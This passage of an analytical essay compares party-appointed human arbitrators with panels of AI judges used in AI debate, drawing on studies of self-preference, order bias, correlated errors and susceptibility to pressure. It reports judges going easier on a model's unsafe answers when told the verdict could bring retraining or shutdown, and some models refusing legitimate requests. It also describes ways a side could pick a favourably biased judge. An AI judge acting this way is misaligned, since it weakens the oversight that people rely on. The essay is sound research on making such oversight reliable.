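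Rogers adds that an experiment on a single bias leaves out others that may offset it. Arbitrators may want to keep their colleagues' good opinion or fear that dissent will harm them professionally. They may also sympathise with the weaker party, as Puig and Strezhnev themselves argued in *The David Effect* (2017). Puig and Strezhnev acknowledge that their experiment measured individuals' leanings and cannot show how those leanings affect a tribunal's joint decision.

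The voting model gives a rough estimate of how much an effect of this size could reduce a panel's accuracy. Averaged over cases in which its side is right and cases in which it is wrong, an appointee votes for its own side with probability (1 + b)/2. An impartial judge does so half the time, so a rise of 20 percentage points corresponds to b = 0.4. With judges of accuracy 0.7, the panel's accuracy falls from 78.4 to 73.0 percent, which removes nearly two thirds of the benefit of adding the two appointees. But arbitrators have wide discretion over costs and less over who wins, so 0.4 is probably too high for the main verdict.

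Parties choosing arbitrators who already lean their way would add to this effect. Donaubauer, Neumayer and Nunnenkamp found in *Winning or Losing in Investor-to-State Dispute Resolution* that arbitrators' roles in earlier investment cases mattered for the case at hand, as we would expect if parties can predict a person's leanings from their record.

The tribunal that settled the boundary of Alaska is an extreme example of selection. The United States and Great Britain each appointed three members. Rogers recounts that one American appointee had already publicly endorsed his country's position, another was a senator known for his hostility to Britain, and the third, Elihu Root, was serving as Secretary of War. Their backgrounds were enough to predict their votes, without any affiliation effect.

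Appointing parties can also put pressure on arbitrators, which Puig and Strezhnev's design left out. In the *Loewen* case, government officials told the United States' appointee, before he accepted the post, that "if we lose this case we could lose NAFTA", the North American free trade agreement. The United States won, and the arbitrator later said that he had felt the pressure.

The experiment measured the effect of affiliation, which is the easiest part of partisanship to remove from a panel of AI judges, because the judges need not be told which side appointed them. Blind appointment does not stop a side from selecting a favourable judge. The side can still choose a model whose leanings it has tested, and by running the model on hundreds of similar debates, it can test it far more thoroughly than any party can test an arbitrator. The 20-point effect is therefore most relevant to human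 appointees, and AI judges that showed little effect of affiliation could still be highly partisan overall.

### What a dissent does for a career

Critics of party appointment suspect that arbitrators favour the party that named them in order to get more appointments. In *Dissenting for career advancement*, Peinhardt and Miller (2026) looked for this incentive in the careers of 472 investment arbitrators between 1993 and 2022. The data cover 4,472 appointments, including work as a lawyer or expert witness. Arbitrators dissented in 14 percent of the cases. Most never dissented, and most of the rest did so only once.

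The researchers compared the roles people held after their first dissent with the roles of people who had not yet dissented or never did. The table gives the change in the predicted probability of each role.

| Role in a later case | Change after a first dissent, in points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrator appointed by the claimant | +11 | 1 to 22 |
| Arbitrator appointed by the respondent | +28 | 13 to 42 |
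| Chair | −17 | −23 to −10 |
| Lawyer for the claimant | −10 | −14 to −6 |
| Lawyer for the respondent | −8 | −14 to −2 |
| Expert witness | −4 | −6 to −1 |

The changes add up to zero because the model predicts which role a person will hold in a given case, not how many cases they will get. After a first dissent, party appointments made up a larger share of an arbitrator's cases, but the total number of cases could have risen or fallen.

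Peinhardt and Miller call these results correlations and do not claim to show what caused them. Another plausible explanation is that arbitrators who dissented may simply have continued in the roles they already held. Party appointees write nearly all dissents, so people who usually sit as party appointees have more opportunities to dissent than people who usually chair tribunals or represent clients. The model controls for an arbitrator's gender, professional background and country, and for the year and rules of the case, but not for the roles the arbitrator held before dissenting.

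An earlier unpublished study by Strezhnev, which Rogers cites, also linked dissents with fewer appointments as chair but found no link with later party appointments. The evidence that dissenters are appointed chair less often is therefore stronger than the evidence that parties appoint them more often.

If dissents do lead to more appointments, arbitrators have an incentive to write them. A party choosing an arbitrator wants someone who will take its side seriously, but has little public information about how candidates behave in private deliberations. Investors can learn something about an arbitrator from a dissent in favour of another investor. In Peinhardt and Miller's data, a dissent that favoured the claimant was associated with a 19-point rise in the probability of appointment by claimants, and one that favoured the respondent with a 27-point rise for respondents.

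Arbitrators who hope to chair tribunals, however, have reason to avoid a partisan reputation and to stay on good terms with colleagues from both sides. Where the two appointees choose the chair, a candidate known as an ally of investors needs the approval of the government's appointee. Peinhardt and Miller suggest that such incentives help explain why arbitrators seldom dissent. They also cite Weijia Rao's finding that arbitrators tend to vote against their earlier reputations, perhaps to appear neutral, and say that future research needs to reconcile her result with theirs.

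An AI judge has no career, but the company that sells it has a financial interest in getting it appointed. If debaters could choose among commercial judge models, a company might gain customers by making its model favour whichever side appointed it. Another might advertise its model's record of impartial votes in the hope that panels would use it as chair. Without demand for impartial chairs, the market would reward only partisanship.

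Peinhardt and Miller's evidence on the direction of dissents is less consistent than their evidence on careers. Claimants' appointees favoured claimants in 70 percent of first dissents, and respondents' appointees favoured respondents in 76 percent, but Peinhardt and Miller also describe almost all of the dissents in their data as favouring the appointing party. Their counts imply that 83 arbitrators dissented at least once and that there were between 120 and 128 dissents in all. Even if every dissent after an arbitrator's first favoured the appointing party, the overall share would be only about four in five.

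A table of first dissents in the same paper seems to be mislabelled. It lists 142 grounds of disagreement, such as jurisdiction or damages, which is too many for 83 first dissents, because the researchers found only 23 dissents with more than one ground. The total fits the full set of dissents much better. Of the 142 grounds, 106 came from dissents that favoured claimants and 36 from dissents that favoured respondents, so the 27-point rise for respondents is based on at most 36 dissents.

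Peinhardt and Miller attribute the difference from van den Berg's 100 percent to the choice of cases or to coding. Coding could explain much of it, because van den Berg recorded whether the dissenter's party had lost at least in part, while Peinhardt and Miller judged which party the opinion favoured on balance. If an investor wins half of its claim and its appointee writes that it should have received less, the opinion fits van den Berg's pattern, but Peinhardt and Miller would count it as against the investor. Puig's 65 percent is close to the newer figures, although he classed the remaining opinions as unclear. On a fair reading, between two thirds and four fifths of dissents by party appointees clearly favour the party that appointed them.

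### Arbitrators who are partisan by agreement

All of these arbitrators were supposed to be neutral, but McLean and Wilson describe American court decisions that let parties agree to appoint openly partisan ones. In *Sphere Drake* (2002), a federal appeals court held that parties may waive the statutory ban on "evident partiality" for the arbitrators they appoint. Judge Easterbrook wrote that party-appointed arbitrators are generally "supposed to be advocates". In 1989, a California court had reasoned that two opposed biases could offset each other and leave the tribunal as a whole effectively neutral.

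Other courts set limits on what a partisan arbitrator may do. A federal court in Connecticut held that an openly partisan arbitrator must still take part fairly, honestly and in good faith, and it faulted one for discussing the merits with the party that appointed him without telling the other side. The Supreme Court of New Jersey required even a party's own arbitrator to disclose conflicts of interest, in a case where the arbitrator had long been a creditor of the party that chose him.

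Openly partisan panels split much more often than nominally neutral ones. McLean and Wilson quote a practitioner who expects the neutral arbitrator and one appointee to outvote the other appointee in almost every case. Nominally neutral investment tribunals split in roughly 14 to 22 percent of cases. The comparison is loose, since it sets one lawyer's impression of American practice beside counts from investment cases. But a gap this wide suggests that a duty of neutrality makes appointees less partisan, or at least less willing to dissent openly.

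Restraint is valuable if it makes appointees judge the case on its merits. It may be harmful if it only hides their partisanship, because a chair who thinks a partisan is neutral may treat that person's opinion as independent evidence. A chair who knows that both colleagues are advocates can discount what they say. The arbitrator Hans Smit, whom Rogers cites, wanted to ban party-appointed arbitrators unless everyone fully disclosed and accepted their role as advocates. No study compares the accuracy of the two kinds of panel, and such a comparison would be hard in arbitration because there is rarely an agreed right answer. In AI debate, a researcher could test both kinds on questions with known answers, instructing the appointed judges to be loyal in one condition and impartial in the other.

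McLean and Wilson doubt that openly partisan arbitrators should vote on every question, because their votes cancel out. They would leave disputes over evidence and procedure to the neutral arbitrator alone. All three arbitrators would take part in rulings that could end a claim, so that each party has someone inside the tribunal to argue for it. Rogers defends a related role for appointees, as devil's advocates against a hasty consensus.

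### Trust in a tribunal the parties helped to choose

Jan Paulsson, the arbitrator who sees a moral hazard in party appointment, would end the practice or at least police it. In Brower and Rosenberg's summary of his proposal, the parties jointly or a neutral body would choose every arbitrator from an existing list of qualified people. Paulsson denies that a party has any right to name an arbitrator and thinks parties value the practice mainly because they expect their nominee to help them win. Some governments have moved away from party appointment. The Netherlands, for example, dropped it from its new model investment treaty.

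Brower and Rosenberg reply that the right to appoint an arbitrator is long established in treaties, and that a party gains little from one guaranteed vote out of three. But in the voting model, a guaranteed vote is valuable even if the partisan arbitrator persuades nobody.

Their stronger argument is that a party that helped create the tribunal is more likely to see the process as its own, and so less likely to challenge the award if it loses. They also doubt that an institution could judge how much a party would trust a given arbitrator, and they expect politics to influence who gets onto an official list.

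Surveys confirm that the parties' side of the profession likes party appointments. In the 2017 survey on confidence in them, 66 percent of respondents wanted to keep them, and only 7 percent had a lot of confidence in institutions to make good appointments. In a 2008 survey that Rogers also cites, 84 percent of respondents reported that opponents had complied in full with awards in more than 76 percent of cases. But that survey did not compare awards from party-appointed tribunals with those from other tribunals. Losers may comply because courts would enforce the award anyway, or because they want to keep doing business with the winner.

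People who are not parties may see things differently. In an experiment that Rogers describes, Marceddu and Ortolani found that participants viewed investment disputes more favourably when permanent judges decided them. As Rogers points out, the researchers deliberately recruited from circles critical of investment arbitration, and they described one option as a "temporary adjudicatory body" and the other as an international court dealing with human rights. The result therefore does not show what the public thinks. Still, Rogers agrees with the critics that a mature system needs legitimacy in the eyes of others affected by its decisions, as well as the confidence of the parties.

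The argument from trust also applies to AI debate when the debaters represent people or organisations that must accept the verdict. Suppose two companies use AI advocates to settle a contract dispute, and either could walk away. A slightly less accurate panel that both will obey may be worth more to them than a more accurate one that the loser ignores. The same could be true of a developer and an outside auditor who have agreed to be bound by a debate about a new model's safety. The developer's consent matters less when a regulator can impose a decision, and consent does not matter at all in a training run.

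Even in the auditor's case, the people whom an unsafe model might harm have no seat on the panel. They gain nothing from the developer's confidence in its own appointee, and they suffer much of the harm if that appointee's vote helps produce a wrong verdict. They need the verdict to be accurate, so the argument from trust gets weaker the more a verdict affects outsiders. The surveys also don't show what the parties' confidence depends on. Respondents compared party appointment with appointment by an institution, and nobody asked them whether they would trust a tribunal as much if their appointee could question the advocates and join the deliberations but had no vote.

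## Bias and shared errors among AI judges

An AI judge that does not know who appointed it may still favour a side whose writing it finds familiar. Even judges that favour neither side may add less to a panel than the voting model predicts, because different AI models often make the same mistakes.

### Favouring the same model family

Same-family preference is hard to measure, because a judge that often picks answers from its own family may be biased toward them or may be picking the better answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated the two explanations using four families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A model from each family answered 194 open-ended prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No model judged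 its own answers, only those of other models in its own family and in the other families. If a judge picked different winners in the two orders, the researchers counted a tie.

Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers can give a misleading measure of bias, because the answers differ in quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62 percent of the available support and other families' answers 46 percent, an apparent bias of 16 points. But Qwen's answers were the strongest, and every judge tended to prefer them. The Yi judge looked unbiased because it gave Yi's answers about as much support as other families' answers, even though Yi's were the weakest.

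The corrected estimator keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. It compares how well Yi's answers did with the Yi judge and with the other three judges.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own judge (%) | Average support from the other judges (%) | Same-family lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
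| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |

The support that judge j gives to family c is 0.5 + u(c) + g(j, c), where u is the general strength of the family's answers and g is the judge's favouritism toward that family. Both u and g average zero across the four families. For family f, the obvious test gives 4/3 × [u(f) + g(f, f)], which mixes strength with favouritism. The corrected test removes u and gives 4/3 × g(f, f).

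The lift was positive in all four families and averaged 6.7 points. On 248 comparisons where two human annotators agreed, accounting for their verdicts barely changed the estimated effect.

Familiarity may explain much of the same-family effect. Text from their own family was more predictable to the judges, which gave each word or word fragment about twice the probability they gave to other families' text. Adjusting for predictability reduced the effect by 61 percent. Awuni and colleagues do not treat that as proof that familiarity causes the effect, since good writing may also be more predictable.

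On average, a judge gave its own family 55.1 percent of the support, where an impartial judge would give 50. In the voting model, that corresponds to a partisanship of about b = 0.1, a quarter of the 0.4 implied by the experiment on human arbitrators. That much partisanship would lower the accuracy of a panel of three 70 percent accurate judges from 78.4 to 76.8 percent. The true partisanship could be larger, because counting reversed choices as ties hides some favouritism. Among pairs where the judge kept its choice, the lift was 21.1 points, or roughly b = 0.3, but those pairs overrepresent the more consistent judges.

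Awuni and colleagues also compared a balanced panel of four judges with panels in which one judge came from the same model family as one of the two candidates. Switching panels changed 18.5 percent of outcomes. Favouritism probably explains only part of this, since dropping one family from a balanced panel changed between 2.2 and 13.4 percent. Not every changed outcome was a mistake, because open-ended prompts often have no single right answer. The models all date from 2024, and the study did not cover mathematics or code.

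A side looking for a favourable judge might do better to consider the judge's bias toward the first answer than its model family. The Gemma judge reversed its choice in 78.8 percent of pairs when the order changed, as it would if it picked the first answer about 88 percent of the time. For a side whose answer always appears first, appointing that judge would be equivalent to a partisanship of about 0.76. Running each debate in both orders would remove the advantage. Requiring judges to have a minimum level of ability would also help. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping the order changed 32 percent of verdicts from a very small Qwen model but only 12 to 15 percent of those from several MiniMax models.

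Some newer evidence casts doubt on whether AI judges favour their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then rate all the selections with their sources hidden. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by more than a point on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for quality and leaving out two judges that put at least 81 percent of their ratings on two neighbouring scores, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.003 points.

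The two results are compatible if favouritism works mainly through wording. Chae and colleagues removed wording as a factor by having every model choose from the same prewritten sentences, while the judges in *Who Judges Matters* read full answers. Debate judges also read full arguments, so the larger effect is probably the better guide to debates. But *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study of whether AI systems play down controversies about their creators, found no significant bias among its judge models towards their own companies, for any of the seven it checked.

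A judge's preference for its own model family gives neither side an advantage when both debaters are copies of one model, because their arguments should be equally familiar to the judge. The preference matters when the sides use different models, as two rival developers would.

### Telling a judge who appointed it

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI judge's verdicts change when it is told which side appointed it. Puig and Strezhnev's test on arbitrators would be easy to repeat with an AI judge. A researcher could show a model the same debate three times, saying once that the first side had appointed it, once that the second side had, and once nothing about who had. For now, the evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of information about a judge's ties.

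The closest evidence comes from the second half of the study by Chae and colleagues. They paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, then told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Some of these labels were false. All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own. The gap averaged about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whether the label was true or false. Compared with the judges' earlier scores, the "own" label raised ratings and the "other" label lowered them.

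Real model names can have stronger effects. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, whichever model had written the text, and false labels shifted preferences by up to 50 percentage points. So the label does not always help the judge's own family, and a Gemini judge might mark down arguments it knew were Gemini's.

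Being appointed by one side is a weaker tie than having written its arguments, but it may still be enough to bias a judge. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites earlier work in which sorting models into arbitrary groups changed how they divided resources, with larger effects in more capable models. But *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning with ten models and found that, without an assigned persona, the models did not reason towards a preferred conclusion as people do. The 20-point effect among arbitrators is therefore a poor guide to the effect in models, which could be larger or smaller.

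A side might also pressure the judge it appoints. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, asked nine current models to estimate an account balance for an auditor. Management gave two reasons for its low figure, but documents supported only one, so the evidence pointed to an estimate halfway between management's figure and the auditors' expectation. Someone then objected to the model's estimate without new evidence.

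When the client's chief financial officer asked for a lower figure, the models complied in 2 of 371 trials. They deferred more to the partner in charge of the audit. Six GPT-6 and Claude models raised their estimates in 25 percent of trials when the partner said the estimates were too low, compared with 4 percent when a message only asked them to confirm. These six rarely lowered their estimates at the partner's request, but two smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, did so in 81 of 86 trials.

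Hints of a reward backfired. When the financial officer mentioned a possible job for the human auditor, the models referred the matter to a senior colleague in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 when the officer added an irrelevant remark instead.

An appointed judge may therefore resist its side more or less depending on how the panel describes their relationship. A judge told to be neutral might treat its side's messages as the models treated the client's, while one told that it serves the side might treat them as instructions from a superior. Wang tested pressure but not appointment, so this is conjecture.

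A side that can write its judge's instructions may not need to pressure the judge to win its favor. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models as representatives in tasks such as selling a car, where the other party tried to extract secrets or concessions. Nine models failed their own side in no more than a fifth of trials. Three others failed in more than half, mostly by refusing legitimate requests. The models were negotiating rather than judging, but the results suggest many models could follow an instruction to protect one side. Whoever runs the panel should therefore write the instructions for all the judges.

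Judges should also not be told which side appointed them, because reading their reasons would probably not reveal any resulting bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges preferred answers labelled as coming from experts or other people to those labelled as coming from AI, but almost never mentioned the label in their explanations.

Even with blind appointment, judges could be biased by the consequences of their verdicts. *Context Over Content* (2026) told three AI judges what their verdicts would mean for the model they were assessing. The judges called fewer of its answers unsafe when told the consequence was retraining or shutdown, and also when told it was deployment. In a debate over whether to release a system, the arguments would make the stakes obvious, so a judge could become lenient towards the developer without knowing who had appointed anyone.

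### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers began using panels of AI judges partly to reduce such biases. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues found that a panel of smaller models from different developers outperformed a single large judge across six datasets. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues found that panels made judgments up to 15 percent more consistent, for instance when the order of the answers changed. But a panel can be consistently wrong, and adding judges corrects mistakes only if the judges make different ones.

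Suppose three judges each answer seven of ten questions correctly. If their nine mistakes fall on nine different questions, the majority is right every time. If all three miss the same three questions, the majority is right seven times out of ten, no better than a single judge.

Statisticians measure this overlap by the correlation between judges' errors, written φ. It is 0 when one judge's mistakes reveal nothing about another's and 1 when the judges always fail together. A panel of k judges with an average correlation of φ is worth

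n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. At φ = 0.39, three judges are worth about 1.7 votes and nine are worth 2.2. No number of judges can be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The value of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. Judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94 percent as a panel. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although finding the best judge requires questions with known answers.

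All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

Some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings, because the annotators often disagreed. But the judges' errors overlapped at least as much (φ = 0.44) on a test with definite answers, in which they compared two responses. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the correlation, and asking the judges to reason step by step increased it. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a standard statistical method for combining unreliable raters, recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy.

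Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped either. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most similar pairs were all from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. By the same measure, ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, although Kohli estimated this from pooled answers rather than by tracking individual annotators.

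Correlated errors also change how much harm partisanship does. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* describes a model in which some questions are harder than others for every judge, so judges tend to make mistakes on the same questions. The table below applies this model to panels of three judges who are each right 70 percent of the time. Partisanship of 0.1 is about the size of the same-family effect, and 0.4 matches the experiment on arbitrators.

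| Correlation between errors | Impartial appointees (%) | Partisanship 0.1 (%) | Partisanship 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 73.0 |
| 0.20 | 74.5 | 73.6 | 71.6 |
| 0.39 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 70.8 |
| 0.44 | 71.8 | 71.5 | 70.7 |

Each entry is 0.70 + (1 − b)²(A − 0.70), where A is the impartial panel's accuracy. As before, the appointees add accuracy only when both vote on the merits. The formula assumes that loyalty is no more common on hard questions than on easy ones.

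Full partisanship by the two party-appointed judges lowers a panel's accuracy by 8.4 points when the judges' errors are independent. At the correlation Kohli measured, it lowers accuracy by only 2.2 points, because those two judges would add little even if they were impartial. The main objection to party appointment is therefore weaker for AI panels than for human ones, but the case for having three AI judges at all is weaker too.

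### Mistakes that every judge makes

Some shared errors matter more than the average correlation suggests, because they produce confident agreement on a false answer. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, call this false consensus. They took a set of short factual claims, changed a number or a name in half of them, and asked three small models from different developers whether each claim was true. They then looked at the altered claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, could recognise as false.

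The three judges unanimously accepted 15.9 percent of the claims with an altered number, about three times the rate that independent errors would produce. They unanimously accepted 3.1 percent of the claims with an altered name, which is 18 times the rate expected from independent errors. A common safeguard sends a case to a person when the judges disagree, but it would have missed all of these claims.

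More capable judges did not solve the problem. Of 190 scientific claims that published research contradicted, the panel of small models unanimously accepted 10, and a panel of much larger models accepted 21. When the small judges received a trusted passage on the subject, however, they did not unanimously accept any false claims, either altered or scientific. When a crude search tool replaced the trusted passages, the panel still accepted few false claims but approved only about 30 percent of the true ones, down from 60 percent.

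This is encouraging for debate, since an opponent who quotes the correct figure supplies the kind of evidence that helped these judges. But the passages in *JuryProbe* were reliable by design. A debate judge must decide whether a quotation is genuine, and another model with the same gaps in its knowledge may not be able to help.

AI judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a system that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. The judges scored essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, and the researchers compared their scores with human ones. They then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales.

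Three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judged the same 84 items. Of their 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0 percent) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The expected rate was 50.3 percent, based on how often the models gave the same wrong answers on comparable items. More expensive models from the same companies repeated Jev's wrong answer 94.8 percent of the time. Taking the median of several judges' marks never significantly improved on the best single judge.

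The human marks may explain some of the models' apparent errors. People disagreed on 62 of the 72 items that several of them had marked, so the models may have agreed on a defensible answer that the majority rejected. In that case the models made fewer mistakes than the marks suggest, but their answers were still just as similar to one another.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do when experts disagree. Three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination, using the official marking rules and a reference answer. On ten of the essays, the examiners and models broadly agreed.

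The other five answered a question about when a company is bound by its director's acts. Some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code, and the marking rules do not specify how serious that omission is. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 marks out of 10, while the third, stricter examiner gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 marked in or near the majority's range, three marked between the two ranges, and one came close to the strict examiner's marks. None matched that examiner consistently, whatever the model's size, price or developer.

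The finding rests on very few answers, with only three used to classify the models. Nobody established that the strict examiner was wrong. If a dispute depended on the strict examiner's reading, a side that held it could search all 26 models without finding one that agreed. It could instruct a model to argue for that reading, but the model's vote would then reflect the instruction and not independent support.

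### Whether rival sides would choose more varied judges

No experiment has compared the judges that rival sides would pick with those that a single organiser would pick, so the case for variety rests on inference. An organiser naturally wants the most accurate models, but in Kohli's data these tended to fail on the same hard items. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, slightly fewer than the 2.09 that the formula gives for seven judges with the average correlation. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that an organiser who selects judges for their agreement with human experts also tends to screen out anything resembling the minority view.

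Each side wants a judge that will take its case seriously, and may look for one among less popular models, models trained on specialist material, or models from another country. Two rival sides with opposing aims could well choose judges that are less similar than those one organiser would choose by a single standard.

The possible gain is modest. If rival appointments reduced the correlation from 0.39 to 0.20, the panel in the table would improve from 72.2 to 74.5 percent, but partisanship of about 0.3 would cancel that improvement. If the sides simply chose models from different developers, the correlation might fall only from 0.44 to 0.39, a gain of about 0.4 points. Partisanship of about 0.1 would cancel that gain. *Who Judges Matters* found a same-family effect of roughly that size, so a side that appoints a judge from its own model's family may add enough bias to offset the benefit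 of variety.

Judges also need to differ in what they know, not only in which side they favor. Suppose one side's argument contains a false date that every available model accepts. Three impartial judges would all be misled. With loyal appointees, the other side's judge votes the right way, but only out of loyalty, and the chair, who also accepts the date, still decides the case for the side that used it. The split vote is no useful warning of the error, because loyal appointees disagree on every question, including the easy ones.

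Whoever runs the panel could check for shared errors before the debate by giving candidate judges questions with known answers and comparing their mistakes. Kohli recommends reporting the effective number of votes for any panel. A party-appointed panel could also reject an appointee whose errors closely match those of a judge already chosen. The sides would still choose their judges, but no judge would largely duplicate another's errors. The test questions would have to be similar to those in dispute. In *JuryProbe*, the same three judges' errors overlapped strongly on altered numbers but little on claims that contradicted themselves, so a panel that passed on one kind of claim could fail on another.

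## Whether a partisan member improves deliberation

Two partisan appointees who cancel each other's votes can still affect the verdict by changing the chair's mind. Suppose the chair would be right with probability c when deciding alone. After hearing the appointees, it corrects a share k of the verdicts it would have got wrong and abandons a share h of those it would have got right. Its accuracy becomes

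c(1 − h) + (1 − c)k.

A chair with an accuracy of 0.7 is right more often than wrong, so deliberation helps only if the share of wrong verdicts it corrects is more than 7/3 times the share of right verdicts it overturns. Three impartial judges of the same accuracy who vote without conferring are right 78.4 percent of the time. To match them, partisans would have to correct 28 percent of the chair's errors without causing any new ones. If they also talked the chair out of 5 percent of its right verdicts, they would have to correct about 40 percent of its errors. The target is lower for AI judges because they make some of the same errors. At the correlation Kohli measured, three impartial judges are right only 72.2 percent of the time, and partisans could match that by correcting about 7 percent of the chair's errors and causing none.

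Rogers defends party appointment on the ground that appointees improve deliberation. She argues that tribunals tend to agree too soon, and that an appointee who leans towards one party has a reason to challenge the emerging consensus. The appointee also brings that party's outlook to the discussion and offsets the other party's appointee.

### Groupthink on tribunals

The psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink in the 1970s, arguing that members of a close-knit group can want unanimity so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. He was trying to explain foreign policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs, the botched American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, one of President Kennedy's advisers, doubted the plan but kept quiet because the senior advisers all agreed.

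Rogers finds the same conditions in international arbitration. Arbitrators belong to a small community that some of its members call a "club" or a "mafia", and they depend on one another for recommendations and appointments as chair. Prolonging an argument can also cost them money. Some institutions pay arbitrators a share of the amount in dispute, however long they deliberate. Others pay by the hour, but usually less than a law firm partner would earn for the same time. Most awards are confidential and no court reviews their substance, so an outsider is unlikely to correct a hasty consensus.

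Rogers acknowledges that the evidence for Janis's theory is mixed, and quotes a 2005 review in which Robert Baron concluded that thirty years of research had largely failed to support the theory's more ambitious predictions, especially those linking particular conditions to groupthink. This is a serious problem for her argument, because she infers a risk of groupthink in arbitration from those conditions. Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, whose book on group decisions she relies on, call Janis's account "akin to a work of literature". They defend the narrower claim that people suppress doubts because they take their colleagues' agreement as evidence or fear their disapproval.

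The direct evidence of groupthink in arbitration is the high rate of unanimous awards. Rogers uses the same figures to argue that party appointees are less partisan than critics suppose. Both could be true, but tribunals would also be unanimous if most cases had a clear answer. The tribunals in these studies already had party appointees, so if there was groupthink, the appointees did not prevent it. They may have reduced it, but finding out would require a comparison with tribunals that the parties had no part in choosing.

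Studies of American appeals courts, where judges usually sit in threes, are better evidence that panel members influence one another. Rogers cites Pauline Kim's finding that panel colleagues' preferences explain federal appeals judges' behaviour better than the risk of being overruled does. Stefanie Lindquist found that judges dissent more often on courts with more members, and suggested that they worry less about relationships with colleagues they seldom see. Both findings fit the idea that familiarity discourages open disagreement. But the litigants did not choose these judges, and moving towards a colleague's view may bring a judge closer to the right answer or further from it.

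### Assigned and sincere dissent

Janis's remedy was to have the group's members take turns as devil's advocate, arguing against whatever the majority favoured. He had in mind President Kennedy, who gave the role to his brother Robert, apparently with excellent results.

Sunstein and Hastie hesitate to recommend appointing a devil's advocate. According to Rogers, they read the research as showing that sincere dissent can improve a group's performance, but that results for assigned devil's advocates are mixed. Colleagues know the role is artificial and may discount what the advocate says. The advocate has done the job once the objections are raised, and gains nothing by winning the argument.

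Rogers replies that the bias critics complain of is a party appointee's main qualification, because it gives the appointee a commitment that an assigned advocate lacks. The party chose this person for an outlook that fits its case, so the objections will be sincere. The appointee also need not change positions between meetings and has a reason to speak up whenever the majority leans against the appointing party.

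This works best for the selection effect, because an arbitrator who already shared the party's outlook can argue for it sincerely. Rogers also counts the wish to please the appointing party as a useful motive. An arbitrator with that motive has an incentive that assigned advocates lack, but still doesn't believe the party's position. Colleagues who suspect this have the same reason to discount the arbitrator's objections that they have to discount an assigned advocate's.

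Even sincere objections are weak evidence if everyone could have predicted them. Suppose the chair is undecided, and an appointee who judges on the merits is right 70 percent of the time. If the appointee is impartial, its support for the side that appointed it gives odds of 7 to 3 that the side is right. With partisanship of 0.4, the figure suggested by the experiment on arbitrators, the odds fall to about 1.4 to 1, and with complete partisanship they are even, so the chair learns nothing from the appointee's support.

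An appointee's vote against its own side is much more informative than a vote for it. A partisan vote never goes against the appointee's side, so the appointee must have judged the merits, and the odds are again 7 to 3, however partisan the appointee usually is. A chair should therefore give more weight to what appointees concede than to what they defend. Rogers's devil's advocate would mostly contribute the less informative kind of opinion.

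The chair can check an appointee's arguments, unlike their opinions. If an appointee points to a contract clause that the chair has overlooked, the appointee's motives don't change the clause's wording. Partisanship does affect which clauses the appointee mentions, but the other appointee has a reason to point out the rest.

With AI judges, a designer can choose between assigned and sincere dissent. A model instructed to defend one side is an assigned advocate. The designer could get closer to sincere dissent by having each candidate judge the debate with no instructions about sides, then letting each side appoint only a candidate that had independently reached that side's answer. In an easy case, the side with the wrong answer might find no candidate to appoint, which would be useful information for the chair.

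### Bringing a party's outlook into the room

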